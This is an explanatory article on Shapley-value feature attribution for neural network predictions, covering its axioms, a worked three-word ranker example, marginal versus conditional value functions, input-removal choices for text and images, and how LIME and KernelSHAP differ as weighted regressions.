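# Shapley-value attribution for neural network predictions, compared with LIME and other model-agnostic methods, and its use on ranking and retrieval models

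## What does a Shapley value say about a network's prediction?

Shapley-value attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It divides the number the model produced, such as a credit score or the probability that a photograph shows a cat, among the parts of the input. Each part's share is its *attribution*. The rule for the division comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might split it. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to work out what taking part in a game is worth to each player.

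Machine learning researchers began using the Shapley value much later. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain the decisions of any classifier in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), and by 2014 their method also covered models that predict quantities. Shapley values became popular through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the framework and software library that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing explanation methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and argued that the terms in that form should be Shapley values. One of the six was LIME, which fits a small linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of one input.

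A neural network can be treated as a function $f$ that takes a list of inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as pixels, words or the answers on a loan form, and returns a score $f(x)$. (A classifier returns one score per class, and the user picks the class to explain.) If $f$ were a weighted sum, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, input $i$ would contribute $\beta_i x_i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly compares the input with zero. A network's layers combine the inputs in non-linear ways, so what one word adds to the score depends on which other words are present. If two words raise the score only when they appear together, an attribution method needs a rule for splitting the increase between them.

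A *ranker* is a network that takes a search query and a document and returns a relevance score. A search engine runs the ranker on each candidate document and sorts the candidates from the highest score to the lowest. (A retrieval model does similar work one stage earlier, picking the candidates out of a large collection.) For a fixed query, the ranker is a function from a document's words to a score, so one can divide that score among the words as for any other network. This *pointwise* explanation can account for a document's score of 7 but not for its coming third, because its place also depends on the other documents' scores. An explanation of the order itself is called *listwise*.

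### From a network to a game

Shapley's rule applies to games, so using it to explain a network's prediction requires first describing the prediction as a game. A game has a set of *players* $N = \{1, \dots, d\}$ and a *value function* $v$, which gives a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players, called a *coalition*. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the players are a company's employees, the coalition is those who come to work on a given day, and $v(S)$ is that day's profit. For a text model, the players are the words, a coalition is the words one keeps, and $v(S)$ is the network's score when it receives only those words. Most networks need a value in every input slot, so something must stand in for the missing words, and the choice of stand-in can change the attributions a good deal. In the examples with words below, a removed word counts as 0.

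Now let the players arrive one at a time, in random order. When player $i$ arrives, note by how much the value rises or falls. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all $d!$ possible orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$ in order $\pi$. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

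Many orders place the same players ahead of $i$, so there is a shorter way to write the sum. If the coalition $S$ comes first, its members can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders, and those who follow $i$ can arrive in $(d-|S|-1)!$. Collecting equal terms gives the form that most papers print:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

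The weights add up to 1, and each coalition *size* receives the same total weight, $1/d$, so individual coalitions have very different weights. With ten players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while each coalition of four has a weight of 1/1260, because the 126 coalitions of that size split the same 1/10. The formula takes a lot of computation because it needs the network's score on all $2^d$ coalitions, which is more than a million for twenty words.

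### Three words, worked through

Suppose that a ranker scores a document of three words, a, b and c, by the rule $2a + c + 4ab$, where each letter is 1 if the word stays and 0 if it goes. The full document scores 7. The word a is worth 2 by itself and c is worth 1. The word b is worth nothing alone but adds 4 next to a, as an adjective might next to its noun. There are six orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Added by a | Added by b | Added by c |
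|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The subset formula gives the same result. The coalitions without a are the empty one, {b}, {c} and {b, c}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Feature a adds 2, 6, 2 and 6 to them, respectively, so the weighted sum is 4.

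The three values add up to 7, the document's full score. *Leave-one-out*, the obvious alternative, removes one word at a time from the full document and records how much the score drops, which is 6 for a, 4 for b and 1 for c. These drops add up to 11 because removing either a or b loses the whole bonus of 4, so leave-one-out counts the bonus twice. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that in games generally, the amounts that individual players add to the complete group do not usually sum to the group's worth.

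Leave-one-out can also err in the other direction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of evaluating the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so both inputs receive zero, although together they determine the result. The Shapley calculation also considers the case where both values are hidden. If 0 and 1 are equally likely in each place, the probability of a result of 1 is then 3/4. Whichever value is revealed first raises this probability by 1/4, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each input receives 1/8, and the two together account for the full increase of 1/4.

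Removing the word *a* from this document lowers the score by 6, which is its leave-one-out value. Its Shapley value of 4 measures credit, as the average amount *a* adds to the score over all the orders in which the document could be assembled. Both values are correct, but they measure different things. People often read a Shapley value as the effect of removing an input, and that reading is wrong when inputs interact.

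### Why this rule and no other

There are endless ways to divide 7 among three words. The case for Shapley's way is that it alone meets four conditions, which game theorists call axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole. In symbols, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, where $v(\varnothing)$, the score with every input removed, is often taken to be 0.
- *Symmetry*: players who do the same work receive the same share. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
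- *Null player*: a player who never changes the value receives nothing. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- *Additivity*: the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$. If a model's score is the total of two networks' scores, one can explain each network separately and add the results.

(Shapley's own paper has three axioms, because one of them does the work of both efficiency and null player.)

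Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the short proof that only one rule satisfies all four in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The proof uses games in which a fixed group earns a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Every value function with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a sum of such games in exactly one way. The three-word score is the sum of three: a game worth 2 that needs only a, a game worth 1 that needs only c, and a game worth 4 that needs both a and b. In the last game, c is a null player and receives 0, while a and b are interchangeable and must split the 4 evenly. By additivity, a receives 2 + 2, b receives 2 and c receives 1. This calculation doesn't require averaging over orders of arrival. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reach the Shapley value in the same way, splitting each interaction equally among the inputs that take part in it and then proving that the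 result agrees with Shapley's formula.

Lundberg and Lee restate the uniqueness result for explanations of models. They start from explanations of an additive form,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and they ask for three properties. Local accuracy is efficiency under another name: $\phi_0$, the score with no inputs present, and the attributions must add up to $f(x)$. Missingness says that an input already absent from the case at hand receives zero, so it has no work to do when every word is present. Consistency compares two models. If input $i$ adds at least as much in model $f'$ as in model $f$, whatever coalition it joins, then its attribution in $f'$ must be at least as large. Their theorem is that only the Shapley values have all three properties.

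As stated, this is not quite right. Lundberg and Lee rely on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Peyton Young, which, as Hart reports it, requires efficiency, symmetry and a condition on marginal contributions much like consistency. They drop symmetry as redundant, arguing that consistency implies it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample simple enough to check by hand. Suppose we always take the inputs in the same fixed order and credit each with what it adds in that order. The credits sum to the score, absent inputs receive nothing, and an input that adds more everywhere also adds more in the chosen order, so all three properties hold. Yet if two inputs are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, one receives 1 and the other 2, purely because of their order. The theorem holds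 once symmetry is restored and the weights in the printed formula are corrected. These corrections don't change anyone's SHAP values, but the three-property version still appears in Sarpong and Commey's survey.

These axioms are all conditions on the value function $v$, and they don't specify how to build $v$ from the network. Whether they imply anything useful about the network depends on how $v$ is built.

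### What is estimated, and what access it takes

Computing the full sum takes too much computation for most inputs, so practical methods approximate it. Attribution methods differ in which quantity they try to compute and in how much access to the model they need. Papers often conflate these two differences when they contrast "SHAP" with "model-agnostic methods such as LIME".

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove inputs, which model behaviour they examine (such as the prediction or its error), and how they summarise the results as one number per input. Leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP can all examine the same prediction, but they summarise the results differently. Leave-one-out gives the change in the prediction when a single input is removed. LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the scores of many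 masked copies of the input. KernelSHAP also fits a linear model to masked copies, but it weights them so that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when every coalition is included.

A *model-agnostic* method needs only a model's outputs. It submits altered inputs and records the scores, so it works equally well on a network, a decision tree or a service behind a web interface. A *model-specific* method uses the model's internals. DeepSHAP, for example, passes contributions backwards through the network layer by layer, so it needs the activations. Chen and colleagues, who classify 24 Shapley algorithms this way, find that the model-specific ones are generally much faster, while the model-agnostic ones are more flexible but mostly rely on random sampling, so two runs can give different numbers. DeepSHAP has no sampling noise once the reference inputs, the examples whose values replace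 missing features, have been chosen, but it has a bias that extra computing time does not remove.

| | Needs only the model's outputs | Reads the network's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at Shapley values | KernelSHAP | DeepSHAP |
| Aims at something else | LIME, leave-one-out | Plain gradients |

(Plain gradients, the rate at which the score changes as one nudges each input, are there to fill the fourth cell.)

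KernelSHAP is thus as model-agnostic as LIME, so differences in access to the model cannot explain why the two disagree about a prediction. They differ in their targets, and perhaps in how they mask the input and how many masked copies they use. KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP have the same target, so if they use the same reference inputs, any gap between their results is approximation error in one or both. DeepSHAP and LIME differ in both target and access, and usually in how they treat missing inputs, so we cannot tell from a disagreement alone which of these differences produced it.

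## What does it mean to remove an input?

A trained network needs a value in every input slot, so a loan model that takes age, income and debt cannot score an applicant on income alone. Yet the value function must assign a number to the coalition {income}. One could train a separate network for each subset of inputs, such as income only or income and age. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method, Shapley regression values, that does this for linear models. With twenty inputs, it would take more than a million training runs, and all but one of the resulting networks would differ from the one whose prediction needs explaining.

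Practical methods keep a single network and replace the removed inputs with something else. Many methods besides Shapley values do this. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods, including leave-one-out, that mask inputs and differ partly in what they substitute for them.

### Three value functions

Write $x$ for the input to be explained, $x_S$ for the values of the inputs in $S$, and $\bar{S}$ for the inputs outside it. The simplest choice is a single *reference input* $x'$, also called a baseline, which supplies all the missing values:

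$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$$

The attributions then divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$. An input whose value is the same in $x$ and $x'$ always receives zero, because swapping one value for the other changes nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, therefore suggest explaining a bank's loan refusal with a reference that matches the applicant on age and anything else the applicant cannot change, so that all the credit goes to things they can change.

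Usually there is no such obvious choice. People often take all zeros or the average of the data, but zero income is a perfectly informative income, and an average applicant may resemble nobody. (Rankers have a harder version of this problem, since they need a whole reference document.)

The second value function replaces the single reference with *background data*, typically a sample of training examples, and averages over it:

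$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[ f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \right]$$

To value the coalition {income}, one keeps the applicant's income, replaces their age and debt with those of a person in the background data, and runs the network. One repeats this for each person in the background data and averages the scores. This is the *marginal* or *interventional* value function. With 100 background examples, each coalition takes 100 runs instead of the one needed with a single reference. Because Shapley values are additive, the resulting attributions equal the average of those obtained by using each background example alone as the reference. The choice of background therefore determines whether the applicant is compared with, for example, approved applicants or a random sample of applicants.

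The third value function averages only over cases that agree with the kept inputs:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \right]$$

The *conditional* or *observational* value function replaces the removed inputs with values drawn from their distribution given the inputs that are kept. If people with high incomes tend to be older, then keeping a high income makes the substituted ages higher too. This function equals the marginal one when the inputs are statistically independent, but the words in a sentence and the pixels in a photograph are not independent.

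### From the definition of SHAP to the software

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average, and then simplified it step by step:

$$\begin{aligned}
f(h_x(z')) &= \mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_S] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar{S}} \mid z_S}[f(z)] \\
&\approx \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar{S}}}[f(z)] \\
&\approx f([z_S, \mathbb{E}[z_{\bar{S}}]])
\end{aligned}$$

On the left, $h_x(z')$ turns a list of ones (kept inputs) and zeros (missing inputs) into something the model can process. The first line is the definition, and the second specifies that the average is over the missing inputs given the kept ones. The third line drops "given the kept ones", which is valid if the inputs are independent, and gives the marginal value function. The fourth line moves the average inside the model, which is valid if the model is linear, and gives a single reference input made of averages.

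In this derivation, one of the three value functions is the definition and the other two are successive approximations to it. KernelSHAP is usually run with the value function on the third line. Lundberg and Lee treat LIME's way of masking as equivalent to the one on the fourth.

A deep network satisfies neither assumption. Take a model that multiplies two inputs, which are always equal and are 0 or 1 with even chances. Its average output is 1/2, but its output for the average input is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. If both inputs are 1, the attributions must add up to 1/2 under the third line and to 3/4 under the fourth. (The first and third lines happen to lead to the same attributions here, 1/4 for each input, so Sarpong and Commey go a little too far when they write that the marginal and conditional versions differ whenever inputs are dependent.)

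### A copied input

Suppose a model outputs its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the second input always equals the first, and both have mean 0. We want to explain the output when both are 1.

| Inputs kept | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attributions to $(x_1, x_2)$** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

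The two calculations differ in the row where we keep only $x_2$. The marginal calculation draws $x_1$ from the background data, where it averages 0. The conditional calculation uses only cases with $x_2 = 1$, where $x_1$ is always 1 too. Whichever input is added first then raises the value from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives half. A single reference of (0, 0) would give (1, 0), as the marginal calculation does, while a reference of (1, 1) would give (0, 0) because there would be no difference to divide.

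Conditional attributions share credit between correlated inputs even when the inputs aren't exact copies. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, take the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, whose inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and explain its output at (1, 1, 1). The marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3 regardless of the correlations. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, the conditional attributions are 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, so the credit for $x_2$ and $x_3$ becomes more equal as the correlation rises.

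### Credit for an input the model ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use almost the same two-input example to argue that the conditional average is a mistake. Their argument depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Observing that $x_2$ is 1 tells us that $x_1$ is 1 too. Typing a 1 into the model's second slot does nothing to the first slot. They therefore separate the real features of a person from the numbers someone enters into the program. Whatever causes what in the world outside, only the entered numbers cause the output, and an explanation of the output should report what happens when we set some of them and let the others vary as they normally do. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks an intervention,

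$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})],$$

which is the marginal value function. On this view Lundberg and Lee's "approximation" was the right quantity all along, and attempts to bring it closer to the conditional average make it worse.

The conditional version formally satisfies the null-player axiom, even though it credits $x_2$, an input that does nothing in $f$. The axiom concerns the game $v$, and $x_2$ is not a null player in the conditional game, because adding it alone raises the value from 0 to 1. But someone who relies on the axiom presumably cares about inputs that do nothing in $f$.

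Janzing and colleagues also run experiments with linear models, where they take the correct attribution of input $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The marginal Shapley values come closer to this than the conditional ones do. But the formula is itself the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments measure how far the conditional values lie from the marginal ones. Somebody who prefers the conditional version would not accept the formula as the correct attribution.

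Sundararajan and Najmi raise a more practical difficulty. The obvious way to compute a conditional average is to look up the training examples that share the kept values. With continuous measurements, the only match may be the case itself. The first input added then receives the entire difference between $f(x)$ and the average, whichever input it is, so averaging over the orders gives every input the same attribution. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but with conditional averages the other seven also received nonzero attributions, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this problem, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be to count as a match.

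### Inputs unlike the training data

The marginal average is also flawed, because it evaluates the network on inputs that could not occur. If we keep "pregnant" and draw the sex from the background data, the network scores a pregnant man about half the time. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that keeping some pixels of one handwritten digit and filling in the rest from another produces scattered fragments that are not recognisable as a digit. Training does not constrain a network's output on such inputs, so an attribution that averages over many of them may reflect behaviour that never arises in use.

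To measure the damage, they built a test with a known answer. Each of 10,000 synthetic examples had 20 features that were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1, except that in 1% of examples the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest attributions. The marginal values failed to do so in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest, while the conditional values failed far less often. The marginal version splices two examples together, which often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 and so creates an outlier where there was none. This test is close to a worst case for the marginal version because the model was trained specifically to detect broken correlations. The error rates do not carry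 over to models trained for other tasks, but splicing can break correlations in their inputs too.

Frye and colleagues also defend the property of conditional attributions that Janzing and colleagues object to, which is that they can give credit to an input the model does not use. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any dependence on sex. The second network made the same predictions as the first on 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal attribution to sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions were nearly the same for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal attributions let a developer hide a bias by routing it through correlated inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi reach the opposite conclusion about fairness audits, because a conditional attribution can lead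 an auditor to believe that a model uses a feature when it does not.

Both describe the same property. A model that outputs $x_1$ and a model that outputs its copy $x_2$ agree on all data that will ever occur. The conditional version gives both models the attributions (0.5, 0.5), while the marginal version gives (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. Whether the two models should get the same explanation depends on whether the question is about the formula inside the model or the information its predictions carry.

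### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues base the choice on this. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan is asking about the bank's particular model, so they need marginal values. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them, in order, to the average. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because in a model whose log-odds are linear, resetting a feature to its mean removes exactly its marginal attribution. The experiment is therefore best taken as an illustration of what marginal values are good for.

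Their second case is a biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug and isn't interested in the model itself. Using real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the true 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values give some credit to the genes the Lasso left out. But fitting an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, also improved the ranking from marginal values. If the aim is to learn about the world, choosing a more suitable model can therefore provide some of the benefit of conditional values.

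Conditional attributions can also give credit to features the model does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of players, it received credit and the other features lost some, even though the model did not take it as an input. The explanation of a fixed model therefore depends on which unused features the user includes.

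*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position. It brings back the real-world causal relations that Janzing and colleagues set aside, and counts an input's effect on the other inputs as part of that input's contribution. In the copied-input example, the attributions are (1, 0) if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, because setting $x_2$ then leaves $x_1$ unchanged, and (0.5, 0.5) if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. The method therefore requires knowing the direction of causation, and it rarely makes sense to ask which pixel or word causes another.

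Researchers still disagree, even about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP library's method for decision trees, default to the marginal one. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term "SHAP value" alone which version a paper used. For neural networks it is more often the marginal one, mainly because the conditional version requires a model of how any subset of inputs predicts all the others. For the conditional version, Frye and colleagues propose either training a generative model to fill in the missing inputs or training a second network to predict the value function directly.

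### Tables, words and pixels

The choice affects explanations even on ordinary tabular data. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight value functions on five financial and medical risk datasets, using logistic regression and boosted trees. Two versions that draw missing values from the data, one of which treats each missing feature as independent, ranked the features similarly. An all-zero reference produced rankings that matched neither. The study also had 37 people review cases with these explanations. With the zero reference, the odds that they called an explanation clear were 0.57 times the average. With a reference made of feature means, the odds were 1.17 times the average, but that difference was within the margin of error. The display was the same throughout, so the difference in clarity came from the attribution values.

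Text offers more ways to remove an input, and none is neutral. Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word and may leave the sentence ungrammatical. Another option is to keep the word's position but replace its embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network, with zeros or with the embedding of the padding token used to fill out short texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models that generate text one word at a time never learn to treat either replacement as missing information. The model in that paper is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked positions anywhere in a text, so it does learn to treat the mask token as missing information.

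We can also replace the removed word with one sampled from a language model, given the words that remain. This approximates the conditional average and behaves like it. If we remove "York" from "New York City", the sampler will most likely put it back, and much of the credit for "York" goes to its neighbours.

If the reference image is black, a black pixel cannot receive any credit, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. Blurring keeps the coarse shapes and colours of the region it is supposed to remove. LIME usually replaces a patch with the average of neighbouring pixels, which has the same weakness to a lesser degree. A generative model can fill the region with plausible content, but the attribution then depends partly on what that model tends to generate.

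In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how six ways of removing an input affect attributions for Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. One of the six, attention masking, blocks the rest of the network from using a token. With each method, they used KernelSHAP to compute attributions for the model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture, then condensed each set of attributions into a score. The score is high when the words of the question pull the answer towards what the model would say without the picture, and low when the picture pulls it away. Separately, they used each method to remove the whole picture and measured how far the model's answer probabilities were from those it gives with no picture, where 0 would be a perfect match.

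| How they removed parts of the picture | Distance from the no-picture answer | Average score | Average score on wrong answers | Rank correlation with attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 | −0.330 | +0.181 | – |
| Padding-token embedding | 1.45 | −0.439 | +0.034 | 0.986 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 | −0.608 | −0.154 | 0.947 |
| Black | 2.72 | −0.570 | −0.148 | 0.986 |
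| Grey | 3.27 | −0.426 | −0.030 | 0.971 |
| Blur | 3.14 | −0.363 | +0.138 | 0.982 |

Blacking out the picture is clearly different from having no picture. Attention masking comes closest to having no picture, as expected, because it excludes tokens outright. The six methods put the 100 questions in nearly the same order, so comparisons between questions hold whichever method is used, but the level of the score changes with the method. On wrong answers, the average score is positive with three of the methods and negative with the other three, so whether the model's errors look driven by language depends on how the patches were removed. The similar ordering of whole questions also doesn't show how well the methods agree about individual words and patches, which is what someone looking at a single explanation needs to know.

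Attention masking also requires running the model oneself, as does swapping a token's embedding. Anyone can send a blurred photograph or a shortened sentence to a model through a web interface. KernelSHAP is therefore model-agnostic only when the removal method changes nothing but the input one would normally send to the model.

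## How do LIME and KernelSHAP differ when both fit a linear model to masked inputs?

If they remove inputs in the same way, LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the network's scores on masked copies and use its coefficients as attributions. They differ in how much weight they give each masked copy and in whether the linear model must reproduce certain scores exactly. These differences change what the coefficients mean.

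### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier, including one whose actual inputs, such as word embeddings, mean nothing to a person. It has five steps:

1. Represent the input as a list of ones, with a one for each word of a text or each patch of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. Changing a one to a zero deletes that word or greys out that patch.
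2. Pick at random how many parts to keep, then pick that many parts at random. The result is a mask $z'$. Repeat this a few thousand times.
3. Turn each mask back into a real text or image $z$ and run the classifier on it to get $f(z)$, the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. The *kernel width* $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
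5. Find the linear model $g$ that minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty on complexity:

$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is zero if at most $K$ coefficients are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so it forbids explanations with more than $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ features would mean trying every possible set of them, so LIME uses a shortcut called K-LASSO. Lasso regression penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, and relaxing the penalty lets features enter the model one after another. LIME takes the first $K$ to enter and refits their coefficients by least squares without the Lasso penalty.

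Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop, with 5,000 masked copies of the input. Explaining a prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

### The kernel that returns Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee asked which settings of LIME's formula would make its coefficients equal the Shapley values. Their theorem is that one should drop the penalty $\Omega$, keep the squared error, and give a mask that keeps the set $S$ out of $d$ parts the weight

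$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The coefficients of KernelSHAP's regression are exactly the Shapley values if it includes all $2^d$ masks, and estimates of them if it includes only a sample. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) traces the mathematics to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988, before it was used on neural networks. Van Batenburg found that Lundberg and Lee's proof was incomplete and supplied a full one.

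The formula divides by zero for the empty mask and the full mask, so their weights are infinite and the linear model must reproduce those two scores exactly. Its constant must equal $v(\varnothing)$, and the constant plus all the coefficients must equal $v(N)$, which is the efficiency axiom. Software can use these two equations to eliminate two unknowns before fitting, or it can replace infinity with a very large number. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) gives $10^6$ as an example.

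Among the other masks, those that keep the fewest or the most parts get the most weight. With ten parts, a mask that keeps one part or nine has a weight of 1/10, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of 1/700. This is only partly because more masks keep five parts (252) than keep one (ten). The five-part masks have a total weight of 0.36, compared with 1 for the one-part masks.

Solving the regression shows where the rest comes from. The coefficient of part $i$ is

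$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}{d} + \frac{d}{d-1} \sum_{S \neq \varnothing, N} \pi(S) \left( \mathbb{1}[i \in S] - \frac{|S|}{d} \right) v(S),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i \in S]$ is 1 if the mask keeps $i$ and 0 if it does not. Every part begins with an equal share of the total. A mask with a high score then raises the shares of the parts it keeps and lowers those of the parts it removes. A mask that keeps about half the parts separates them most evenly, so it pulls hardest on the coefficients as a whole. Dividing by $|S|(d-|S|)$ cancels that extra pull, which gives every coalition size the same influence. If $i$ is in $S$, the factors in front of $v(S)$ multiply out to $(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!/d!$, which is the weight that $v(S)$ has in Shapley's own formula.

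### Both methods on the three-word document

The ranker from the first worked example scores a document as $2a + c + 4ab$. Suppose LIME uses each of the eight masks once, has no limit on the number of words, fits an unrestricted constant term, and divides a copy's weight by three for every word removed. (This is the exponential kernel with a width of about 0.95, if the squared distance is the number of missing words.) The table compares the ranker's scores with the predictions of the two linear models.

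| Words kept | Ranker's score | LIME weight | LIME's linear model | Shapley kernel weight | KernelSHAP's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 7 | 1 | 6.75 | ∞ | 7 |
| a, b | 6 | 1/3 | 5.75 | 1/3 | 6 |
| a, c | 3 | 1/3 | 3.75 | 1/3 | 5 |
| b, c | 1 | 1/3 | 1.75 | 1/3 | 3 |
| a | 2 | 1/9 | 2.75 | 1/3 | 4 |
| b | 0 | 1/9 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 1/9 | −1.25 | 1/3 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 1/27 | −2.25 | ∞ | 0 |

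LIME fits $-2.25 + 5a + 3b + c$ and KernelSHAP fits $4a + 2b + c$. Only KernelSHAP's coefficients are guaranteed to add up to the score of 7, while LIME's add up to 9.

Dividing LIME's weight by three for each missing word gives the masks the same relative weights as if each word were kept independently with probability 3/4. A word's LIME coefficient is the amount it adds on average when words are kept with that probability. The word a always adds 2, and adds 4 more when b is present, so its coefficient is $2 + 4 \times 3/4 = 5$. The coefficient of b is $4 \times 3/4 = 3$, and that of c is 1. If each word is kept with probability $p$ instead, the coefficients are $2 + 4p$, $4p$ and 1.

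| Method and weights | Probability of keeping a word | a | b | c | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, ever narrower kernel | approaches 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
| LIME, a third of the weight per missing word | 3/4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −2.25 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| KernelSHAP | – | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As the kernel narrows, the fit depends almost entirely on the full document and the copies missing one word, so LIME's coefficients approach the leave-one-out values of 6, 4 and 1.

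With equal weights, the regression coefficients match the Shapley values only because no interaction in this document involves more than two words. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that a regression with equal weights on all masks returns the *Banzhaf values*. These weight all coalitions equally when averaging what a part adds, whereas Shapley values give each coalition size the same total weight. Both rules divide a bonus that needs two words equally between those words. If a bonus of 12 needs all three words, each word has a Shapley value of 4 but a Banzhaf value of only 3, because the other two words are both present in just a quarter of the coalitions. The Banzhaf values add up to 9 instead of 12.

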